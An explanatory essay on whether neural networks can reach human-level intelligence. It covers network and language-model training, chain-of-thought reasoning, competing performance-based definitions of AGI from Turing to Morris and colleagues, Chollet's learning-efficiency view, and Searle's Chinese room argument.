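# Neural networks and human-level intelligence: defining it by performance, and the dispute over real reasoning

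## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple numerical units, and they underlie nearly all of today's leading AI systems. Many forecasts assume that such networks could come to perform every cognitive task a human can, meaning every task whose difficulty lies in thinking, perceiving, remembering or deciding rather than in strength or dexterity. A system that did so would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forecasters usually define the claim by performance, but they must still settle details such as running cost and which human skills count, as AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, pointed out. Critics often answer that such systems do not really reason or understand, however well they perform. That is a separate dispute, though the two are easily confused. Both depend on how these networks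 work and how they acquire their abilities.

### Networks and training

Each unit in a network is called a neuron, after the brain cells that loosely inspired it. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of the connection that carried the number), adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. For example, a neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.4 computes 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 and outputs 0.7. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −0.5 and the neuron would output zero.

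Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its output to the next. In a network that processes images, the early layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The edge detectors develop during training, without a programmer writing them.

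LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described the training loop for image recognition. The machine receives an image and produces a score for each category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to have the highest score. The error is the distance between the scores produced and the scores wanted. The learning algorithm works out how much the error would rise or fall if each weight increased by a tiny amount, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* is a small step size. Backpropagation computes the slopes ∂*E*/∂*w* for all the weights efficiently, working from the output layer back towards the input. The network becomes useful after this step is repeated over a very large number of examples.

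In this procedure, engineers choose the error to reduce, and the algorithm determines how to reduce it. The engineers can inspect every one of the resulting weights, which now number in the billions, without knowing what steps the network takes to reach an answer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call this the black-box problem. It is one reason people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it reasons.

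### From predicting text to chains of thought

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that comes to encode what the token might mean. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" layers mix information from earlier tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. For every token in the vocabulary, the last layer gives the probability that it comes next.

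In the first and largest stage of training, the error for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is about 1.39 if *p* was 0.25 and about 0.69 if *p* was 0.5. Any document supplies its own correct answers, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can use an immense quantity of text from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* describes training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Surprisingly, models trained only to predict the next token could handle a vast range of tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them.

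Developers then train the model further, usually first on examples of instructions and good replies, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, in which a program compares the answer with the known one or runs the code to see whether it works. With such a check, no human has to show the model how to solve the problem.

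A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The technique began as a way of writing prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, with each step spelt out, and found that sufficiently large models would then write out steps of their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that this raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 16% to 47%. The improvement is partly explained by the extra computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text means more computation spent on the problem, and later tokens can draw on partial results already written.

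A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report* shows the difference between explaining an answer afterwards and writing out reasoning early enough that it can affect the answer. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to each line, including the claim that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and rejected the pencil and the candle before answering "a coffee bean".

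Developers now train for this directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reasoning model whose predecessor, R1-Zero, learned without human-written reasoning to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1-Zero's rewards came only from rules. One rewarded correct results, checked by matching answers or running code, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the model stops to re-evaluate its working. R1-Zero also mixed languages and was hard to read. For the final model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for keeping to one language, and finished with training on human preferences.

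R1-Zero's training rewarded the answer and the layout, not the quality of the reasoning. The long, self-correcting text was a by-product that raised the score. An optimist can take this as evidence that reasoning emerges when a task demands it, and a sceptic can take it to mean that the model found a style of text that tends to precede correct answers, since the training record is consistent with both.

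### What "ordinary" means

Claims about AGI from neural networks would mean little if "neural network" covered anything that future researchers might build out of numerical units. The claims that matter for forecasts are about ordinary networks. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gives the clearest account of what that means. In 2016 he described "prosaic AGI" as a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes prosaic AI more loosely, as AI that looks like current systems.

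Under Christiano's definition, building a prosaic AGI would still teach its makers many details about how to design and train powerful models, but it would not require a theory of thinking. His test was whether one could already write down some code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and adjustment of the settings. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build such a system, mainly because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years against approaches that required understanding how to think.

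The boundary between methods already in use and new discoveries about the nature of intelligence is not sharp. The transformer dates from 2017, and training by reward to produce long chains of thought became prominent later, so neither was among the methods in use when Christiano wrote. Most people would count both as engineering rather than discoveries about intelligence, but someone who thinks step-by-step reasoning was the missing ingredient could disagree. The set of methods in use also grows every year. A forecast that AGI will come from ordinary networks is therefore a stronger claim if it covers only the methods in use on a stated date than if it covers any the field has adopted by the time AGI arrives.

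### Possibility, attainability and actuality

People who say that neural networks can reach human-level intelligence may mean any of three things:

- **Possibility:** some neural network, with some setting of its weights, could match the breadth of human cognition.
- **Attainability:** training of the present kind will find such a network.
- **Actuality:** today's systems already match that breadth.

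Actuality implies attainability, and attainability implies possibility, but the reverse implications don't hold. Evidence for or against one claim may have little bearing on the others. A theorem about what networks can compute supports possibility but doesn't show whether training can achieve it. A task that current models fail counts against actuality, but it counts against attainability only if there is some reason to think the failure will persist despite further training.

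*Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) follows the physicist David Deutsch in holding that AGI *must* be possible, but denies that it is attainable with enough data and computing power alone. On this view, we still lack answers to questions such as how people make new explanations and how they formulate criticisms. Such answers would be new ideas about intelligence of the kind that Christiano's definition excludes. Deutsch's claim is about AGI in general, which he conceives as a "universal explainer", able to create new explanations for anything. It applies to neural networks only on the further premise that a network could run whatever program such a machine would run.

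Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that current systems still lack important abilities and that these will arrive fairly soon. He thus denies actuality but apparently accepts attainability. A commenter in the forum discussion *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* questioned how Hassabis could be confident about when the missing pieces will be found if he is not sure he knows what they all are. The commenter proposed forecasting each piece separately (continual learning and hierarchical planning, for example) and guessed that this would lead most people to predict later dates. Hassabis's position supports attainability in the strict sense only if the missing pieces come from methods of the present kind. If one of them requires a new theory of learning, he could be right about AGI and its date even though ordinary networks were not enough.

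*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* also denies actuality, but without listing what is missing. It holds that current systems are not AGI and admits that the reason is unclear. The essay is ambivalent about attainability. It calls present training algorithms laughably crude compared with evolution, but allows that sheer scale may make up for some of the crudeness.

### What "real reasoning" has meant

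Someone could accept all three claims and still deny that any of these systems reasons. Medical diagnosis is a useful example because AI systems can already exceed physicians' accuracy in some simulated settings, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, though they lack the reliability that clinical use requires. Suppose two systems read the same notes about a tired patient with darkened skin, low sodium and high potassium. Both correctly answer "Addison's disease", a failure of the adrenal glands. The first system has stored thousands of case reports and returns the diagnosis attached to the most similar one. The second represents how the adrenal hormones act on the kidneys and works back from the blood results to the failing gland.

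Does either of them understand medicine? Three people could agree about every output and still answer differently. One says both do, because both get the diagnosis right. Another says only the second does. A third says neither does, since neither has ever felt tired or met a patient. Keller and Eisenmann report a framework by Chen and colleagues that captures part of this disagreement. On "ability-based" accounts, a machine understands if it behaves well enough, while on "model-based" accounts it must also have satisfactory internal representations of the world. Neither kind of account includes the third person's requirement.

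Critics have in fact asked for at least four different things under the name of reasoning or understanding:

- **The right inner process:** the system must reach its answers by steps that would work on new cases, such as applying a principle, and not by recalling similar cases.
- **Grasp of meaning:** the system must know what its words mean, which John Searle's Chinese room argument denies of any program that only manipulates symbols.
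- **Contact with the world:** the system's symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception, action or dealings with other people.
- **Consciousness:** there must be something that it is like to be the system, so that it experiences its understanding.

Writers often combine these, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the view that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it grows. It also describes the psychologist Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary and finds only more symbols. The proposed remedy for this lack of meaning is contact with the world. Critics surveyed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) add that the contact must be social and bodily as well. *Six misconceptions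 about large language models* (2026) separates the ideas more carefully. It grants language models a "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them both human-like, embodied understanding and consciousness. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that what researchers have found inside models makes the view that they merely imitate increasingly hard to defend.

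The four demands also lead to different predictions. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* recounts that for a few months after its release in 2022, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. Its training data included many copies of the trick question with equal weights, and it repeated the familiar answer. A complaint about inner process predicts errors of this kind wherever a problem departs from the training data, and anyone can check for them. A complaint about consciousness predicts no particular error unless its author adds a reason why a system without experience should perform worse.

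## How human-level intelligence is defined by performance

### A game in place of a question

The practice of defining machine intelligence by performance goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would have required settling how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", and he thought it absurd to decide the matter by something like an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

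An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a person.

Typed answers hide the players' bodies and voices. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions could cover almost any subject, and his examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine pauses for about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is too small by 100. Turing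 didn't comment on the error, but it helps the machine pass as human, because fast and faultless arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

A machine could therefore lose for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Turing admitted that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can be built that plays the imitation game well. On this view, success in the game is good evidence of intelligence, but a machine may fail only because it imitates people poorly.

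Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Guessing would give 50%. The prediction specifies a task, a human comparison, a level of success, and limits on time and hardware, but not how the machine works. Turing also wanted to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operated because they had used largely experimental methods. That description fits today's trained networks fairly well. He believed the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

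### From one conversation to every job

Turing's test works as a test of general intelligence only if typed conversation can substitute for tests of all other abilities, which many people doubted. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) reported complaints that the test was too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. He found it paradoxical that critics also wanted even broader and harder tests.

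Success at a single task, such as chess, can be a misleading sign of general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* recalls that leading researchers wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They noted that chess might yield to a trick as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, but they saw no sign of one. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would be very close to ultra-intelligence. Programs later beat the best human players but could do almost nothing else.

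In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed a much broader standard: replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample list included financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of them. The Foresight Institute blog post *Robo Habilis* reproduces the main passage. In lecture slides, Nilsson listed the employment test directly after Turing's as a way to tell whether a computational system is intelligent.

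Nilsson soon had to amend his criterion. Many jobs disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, as buggy-whip making did, and employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do. According to MIRI, Nilsson therefore changed the criterion from whether machines have taken over the jobs to whether we can automate them. MIRI's author suggested making this concrete with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each.

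The author doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, which would make them a strange test of *human-level* intelligence. A person might pass all or nearly all of them only by spending a lifetime training for each. Nilsson was right that humans do all of those jobs, but no one person does them all. The phrase "every task a human can do" is ambiguous in the same way, since it may refer to the tasks that one person can do or to those that at least one person somewhere can do.

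### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to replace a single threshold for AGI with a scale. They examined nine earlier definitions, including Turing's, and drew up six principles for a good one. The most important here is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes. A system could therefore qualify without thinking or understanding as humans do, and without being conscious. The team acknowledged in a footnote that research into how networks work internally might one day make it practical to measure processes.

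Another principle is that AGI requires both breadth and depth. Two prominent researchers had argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI because they could discuss many subjects and carry out many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial, but replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough at those tasks for its breadth to count. They considered physical abilities helpful but not required, so a system wouldn't have to do the work of Nilsson's dishwashers and roofers' helpers. They did require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Like the amended employment test, their definition concerns what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. They wanted to judge systems on tasks that people value in real life, even those that are hard to score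 automatically, and to define a series of levels instead of an endpoint.

An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. The chess computer Deep Blue was Exceptional but narrow. For a general system, the level depends on its performance across most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the team judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things. It therefore rated them Emerging AGI overall.

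The phrase "skilled adults" makes the standard higher than it looks, because the comparison group changes with the task. A system's English writing counts as Competent only if it matches the median among people who are literate and fluent in English, and its legal drafting would presumably have to match the median among people who know how to draft contracts. Most people have never learned most skilled trades, so a typical person would probably fall well short of Competent on a long enough list of them.

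The team named no set of tasks for a test and declined to say what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100%.

### The definition as a formula

All of these proposals have the same skeleton. A system *A* qualifies as human-level if, for every task *t* in a set *T*,

*score*(*A*, *t*, *B*) ≥ *Q*(*p*, *R*, *t*)

Here *B* is the system's budget of time and money, *R* is the reference group of humans, and *Q*(*p*, *R*, *t*) is the score that a member of the group at the *p*th percentile gets on task *t*. Suppose the task is to recall a list of 20 words and the median adult recalls 12. If *R* is all adults and *p* is 50, the system must recall at least 12. A looser rule would require the inequality to hold only for a stated share *k* of the tasks in the set.

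Anyone who defines human-level intelligence by performance has to make five choices, and the best-known proposals make them differently:

| Choice | Turing's prediction | Nilsson's employment test | "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Typed conversation on any subject | Paid jobs, including manual ones | Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, with no fixed list |
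| Reference group | A human player | People who do the jobs | Adults with the relevant skill |
| Threshold | Interrogator right at most 70% of the time | "Acceptable" work | 50th percentile |
| Budget | Five minutes and about 125 megabytes | None stated | None stated |
| Rule for combining | Not needed for one task | Share of jobs, up to all of them | Most tasks, with the share left open |

The budget, meaning the resources a system is allowed to use, is the easiest part of a performance-based definition to overlook. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, lists computation, memory, practice examples, elapsed time and calls to outside tools as separate limits, and argues that calling a system general means little until they are fixed. The number of attempts also matters. A system that solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of attempts falls far short of a human who succeeds on 60%.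 With ten independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct solution, the system's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Whether it has beaten the human depends on whether the budget allows ten attempts and whether the human also gets ten.

A comparison with people must also specify what resources the people may use. Morris and colleagues left open whether they may use tools, including AI tools, and thought the answer might vary by task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, Morris and colleagues would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none, because a driver with those aids is the realistic alternative.

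A percentile also shows how a system ranks against people, but not how far its score is from theirs. Nearly every adult can follow a simple story, so a system at the 5th percentile on that task might be only slightly worse than the median, whereas in competitive chess the gap between the 5th percentile and the median is very large. When the size of the gap matters, the definition should state the score as well as the percentile.

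### One system, several verdicts

A 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues covers ten abilities. Suppose a test also covers ten abilities and sets its pass mark at the 50th percentile of adults, and a system scores at the 95th percentile on nine of them and the 5th on memory. Its average is (9 × 95 + 5) ÷ 10 = 86, so it passes if only the average must reach 50, but fails if every ability must. A second system at the 51st percentile on every ability passes under both rules, although its average is only 51.

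Which rule is better depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A doctor with superb diagnostic judgement who forgets each patient's allergies by the afternoon is dangerous, and better judgement won't help. Good notes, however, may make up for the poor memory. How much a poor memory matters in an AI system therefore depends largely on whether external notes count as part of the system and fall within its budget. This question is easier to overlook with an average than with the every-ability rule.

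The every-ability rule would also exclude most adults if the pass mark were the median. Half of all adults are at or above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only (1/2)¹⁰ of adults, about one in a thousand, would be at or above it on all ten. People who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, so the true proportion is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one. If the pass mark were lowered to the 10th percentile, 0.9¹⁰ of adults, or about 35%, would pass, again assuming the abilities were unrelated. To set a standard that an ordinary person could meet, the pass mark and the rule have to be chosen together.

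If the rule requires nine abilities out of ten, with the pass mark back at the 50th percentile, the system with the bad memory passes when compared with adults in general. It may fail again if the reference group is the best experts in each field. In a random group of 10,000 people, 500 do better than a system at the 95th percentile in mathematical reasoning. Far fewer than 500 people in the group are research mathematicians, so all the research mathematicians could do better than the system. If the same is true of its other strengths, the system passes on none of the ten abilities. The verdict would then have changed from fail to pass and back to fail without any change in the system.

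The researchers who declared the models of 2023 to be AGI mostly agreed with Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, who put those models at the lowest level of their scale, about what the models could do, but they defined AGI differently. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues matched to their Exceptional level, three levels higher. A forecast of "AGI by 2035" can therefore be plausible under one of these definitions and reckless under another.

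### Which humans, and how much each task counts

Majumdar objects that "human-level" doesn't define anything, because people differ in upbringing, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to add up abilities. In Majumdar's view, comparing a machine with "a human" is therefore sociological.

This is a good argument against the bare phrase, but a much weaker one against a definition that names its reference group and tasks. The standard "at or above the median of adults aged 25 to 60 in a given country, without tools, on these 200 tasks" may be arbitrary, but it is clear. Majumdar's own alternative is similar. It counts a system as broadly competent if its score on a randomly drawn task reaches a threshold with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the share of failures allowed. This is the share rule, with the threshold set directly instead of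 by a human percentile. The full definition also requires, among other things, that a system transfer what it learns between tasks and estimate its chance of success accurately.

Drawing tasks at random requires deciding how likely each task is to come up, which the formula above leaves out. That likelihood is the task's weight in the average. The system in the example averages 86 because memory has one tenth of the weight. If memory had half the weight, the average would be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 5 = 50, and if it had all the weight, the average would be 5. Majumdar proves more generally that an average that must hold under every possible weighting is no higher than the score on the worst task. The every-task rule is similarly fragile, because adding one perverse task to the list is enough to make a system fail even if it passes all the others.

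Majumdar also makes a stronger claim, that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix of tasks can strip a system of AGI status. The proof doesn't support this in general. It moves weight onto tasks the system fails until failures exceed the definition's limit. If the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on 2%, more than 8 percentage points of weight must shift from successes to failures to change the verdict. Arbitrarily small shifts are enough only for a system already at the limit. The argument does show that anyone claiming AGI should report the task weights and the system's margin of success.

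Majumdar also shows that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The argument resembles a classic theorem that no program can settle every question about the behaviour of other programs. The result still leaves room for ordinary statistical evidence. If a system passes all 300 tasks drawn at random from a pool, it very probably fails fewer than 1% of the tasks in that pool, but this inference doesn't extend to tasks outside it.

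### Who chooses the tasks

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) considers the pool the greatest weakness. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort, so whoever announces success can choose them to suit themselves. A company could select tasks on which its model does well, compare the model with people who have little training in them, and drop any task on which the model does poorly.

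Aguilera Briones scores definitions on whether they can be tested, how much breadth they require, whether they take a position on autonomy, how precisely they set the standard of comparison, and whether they stay stable over time. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check it or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from sources published in 2024 and 2025. Only a loose performance definition supported the claim, while approaches based on a structure of capabilities, psychological testing and learning efficiency did not.

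The low marks for performance definitions are less damaging than they look. Aguilera Briones scored an archetype that specifies no tasks or reference group, so it was bound to do badly on those points. A definition that specified both would do better on the same criteria. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and awarded all the marks alone, and acknowledges that independent scorers still need to test the method.

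The practical remedy is to fix the tasks, weights and pass mark before testing, and to have someone other than the developer choose them. Developers can train for a fixed list of tasks, so Morris and colleagues wanted a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding new ones. Testers can do this without moving the goalposts, which Aguilera Briones warns about, if each version of the test has its own record and changes apply only to later results. More precision and some independent oversight would almost completely meet this objection, which concerns how people use performance definitions and gives no reason to think that performance is the wrong thing to measure.

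### Skill, or the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. This measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far new problems differ from the ones it practised on.

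Suppose two systems play an unfamiliar card game equally well, but one learned from the rules and 20 practice hands, while the other needed 20 million hands. They would get the same score on a test of playing strength. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, provided it didn't start with useful knowledge that the other lacked. It could probably learn another new game quickly, while the second might need another 20 million hands.

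A performance definition can partly meet this by including learning among the tasks. In Majumdar's version, the system must reach the threshold on a randomly drawn task after a limited number of practice rounds, all within the budget. If the task is to learn a new card game in 20 hands, the slow learner fails. Morris and colleagues similarly made learning new skills a prerequisite for generality, arguing that no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance.

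The amended definition still doesn't give Chollet everything he asks for. A network that has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and can now learn almost any new game in 20 hands, would satisfy it. But on Chollet's measure, all that past experience still counts against the network, and a child who learns as quickly from a few years of life would rate higher. Making the performance definition more precise will not remove this disagreement. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do requires the amended definition, and the efficiency of the original training matters there mainly because it affects cost and the availability of data. Judging which system is more intelligent in Chollet's sense also requires knowing each system's training history, which the finished system's scores don't show.

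### Whether human-level is general, or worth aiming at

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field should give up AGI as a goal. Their main premise is that humans aren't general. Evolution specialised us for skills that mattered to survival, so we find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since a program that easily beats him isn't particularly hard to write. Nor can we navigate by echo, as some other animals do. On this account, people feel general because they don't notice the countless problems they can't solve.

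Demis Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and say it would be irrelevant anyway, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Much of this disagreement is about resources. Hassabis and Musk may be right about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, but Goldfeder and colleagues are clearly right about what it can learn in a human lifetime.

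From this premise, they argue that existing definitions of AGI fail at least one of three requirements: a definition should describe something feasible, be consistent, and let people measure progress. A system that is good at every computable task isn't feasible, they argue, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. A system that matches humans is feasible but not general, so calling it general is inconsistent. Measuring progress under a definition based on doing tasks requires an ever-growing set of tests.

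The charge of inconsistency is largely about the word "general". A forecast that networks will match people on every cognitive task that people can do doesn't cover problems that humans can't solve, and it would be the same forecast if everyone stopped calling the result "general". The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't refute it, because the forecast covers only human tasks, which are a small and highly structured part of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist system will usually beat a generalist built with the same resources, because the generalist has to spread its capacity over unrelated tasks. That may be true, but it doesn't undermine the forecast, because a human-level system only has to match people, who also lose to the best protein-folding program.

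They also classify the framework of Morris and colleagues as infeasible, on the grounds that it requires high performance over a wide range of tasks with finite resources. But its Competent level requires only the performance of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the theorem does not show that this is infeasible.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They share Chollet's emphasis on learning but not his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark. Their definition still fits the formula quite closely. The task set is everything humans can do plus useful things beyond that, the threshold is exceeding human performance, and the time spent learning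 either counts toward the budget or becomes the score. The definition also has the same difficulties as earlier ones. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not precisely defined which non-human tasks are useful, and someone still has to decide which skills to test when measuring learning speed.

Their remaining objection is that matching humans is too narrow an aim. They may be right that society would gain more from systems that fill gaps in human ability than from systems that reproduce it. But this is advice about what researchers should try to build, and a more exact definition of human-level performance has no bearing on it. A forecaster could accept the advice and would still need to estimate when, if ever, AI systems will be able to do the cognitive work that people do now.

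## Why a performance definition leaves real reasoning out of the question

Anyone who forecasts when AI systems will match people at cognitive work will meet the objection that such systems do not really reason or understand. If the forecaster defines "match" by performance, there is a short argument that the objection misses the forecast even if it is correct:

1. Under a performance definition, a system is human-level if it scores high enough on the stated tasks, however it produces its answers.
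2. Critics such as the philosopher John Searle hold that a system could produce all the right answers and still understand nothing.
3. The understanding they deny is therefore something the definition does not mention.
4. So their conclusion, even if true, does not show that no system will meet the definition.

A critic can resist step 4 by adding that no machine will perform that well without understanding. This is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, so it needs its own evidence. Searle's argument cannot be that evidence, because it is based on the assumption that a program performs perfectly.

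### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer running the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the programs could answer questions of this kind because they contained a representation of what people know about restaurants.

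Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they give him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to send back. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the symbols he sends back "answers", and the rules the "program".

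The person in Searle's Chinese room eventually becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers in Chinese are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers. Searle is granting here that the behaviour is equal. The person also answers questions about English stories, and to someone outside, the two sets of answers are equally good, although he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

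The reasoning runs as follows:

1. By following the rules, Searle does everything that a computer does in running the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese, since the computer has nothing that he lacks.
4. A person could follow the rules of any other program in the same way, without understanding.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

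Searle combined this conclusion with what he took to be an empirical fact, that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the property by which thoughts are *about* things. It follows that the brain does not produce intentionality just by running a program, and that any machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle accepted that machines can think. In his view, people are such machines, and an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too.

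Searle had already tried the example on several AI researchers. According to the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders said that the man would then contain a subsystem that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands English. Searle thought their only ground for saying so was that the answers came out right, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute.

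He was correct about that, but his own answer also relies on a disputed assumption, that nothing inside the man could understand Chinese if the man himself doesn't. Defenders of the systems reply deny this. The example also depends on an intuition about a feat nobody could perform. A network that uses 100 billion weights for each token has to do at least 100 billion multiplications per token, which would take a person more than 3,000 years at one multiplication a second. It is hard to be confident about what would or wouldn't understand Chinese at the end of such a process.

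The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that it sees and acts. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. He concluded that the camera and limbs add no understanding. His argument is also a problem for critics who think that contact with the world is what language models lack, because it implies that a robot could have that contact and still not understand.

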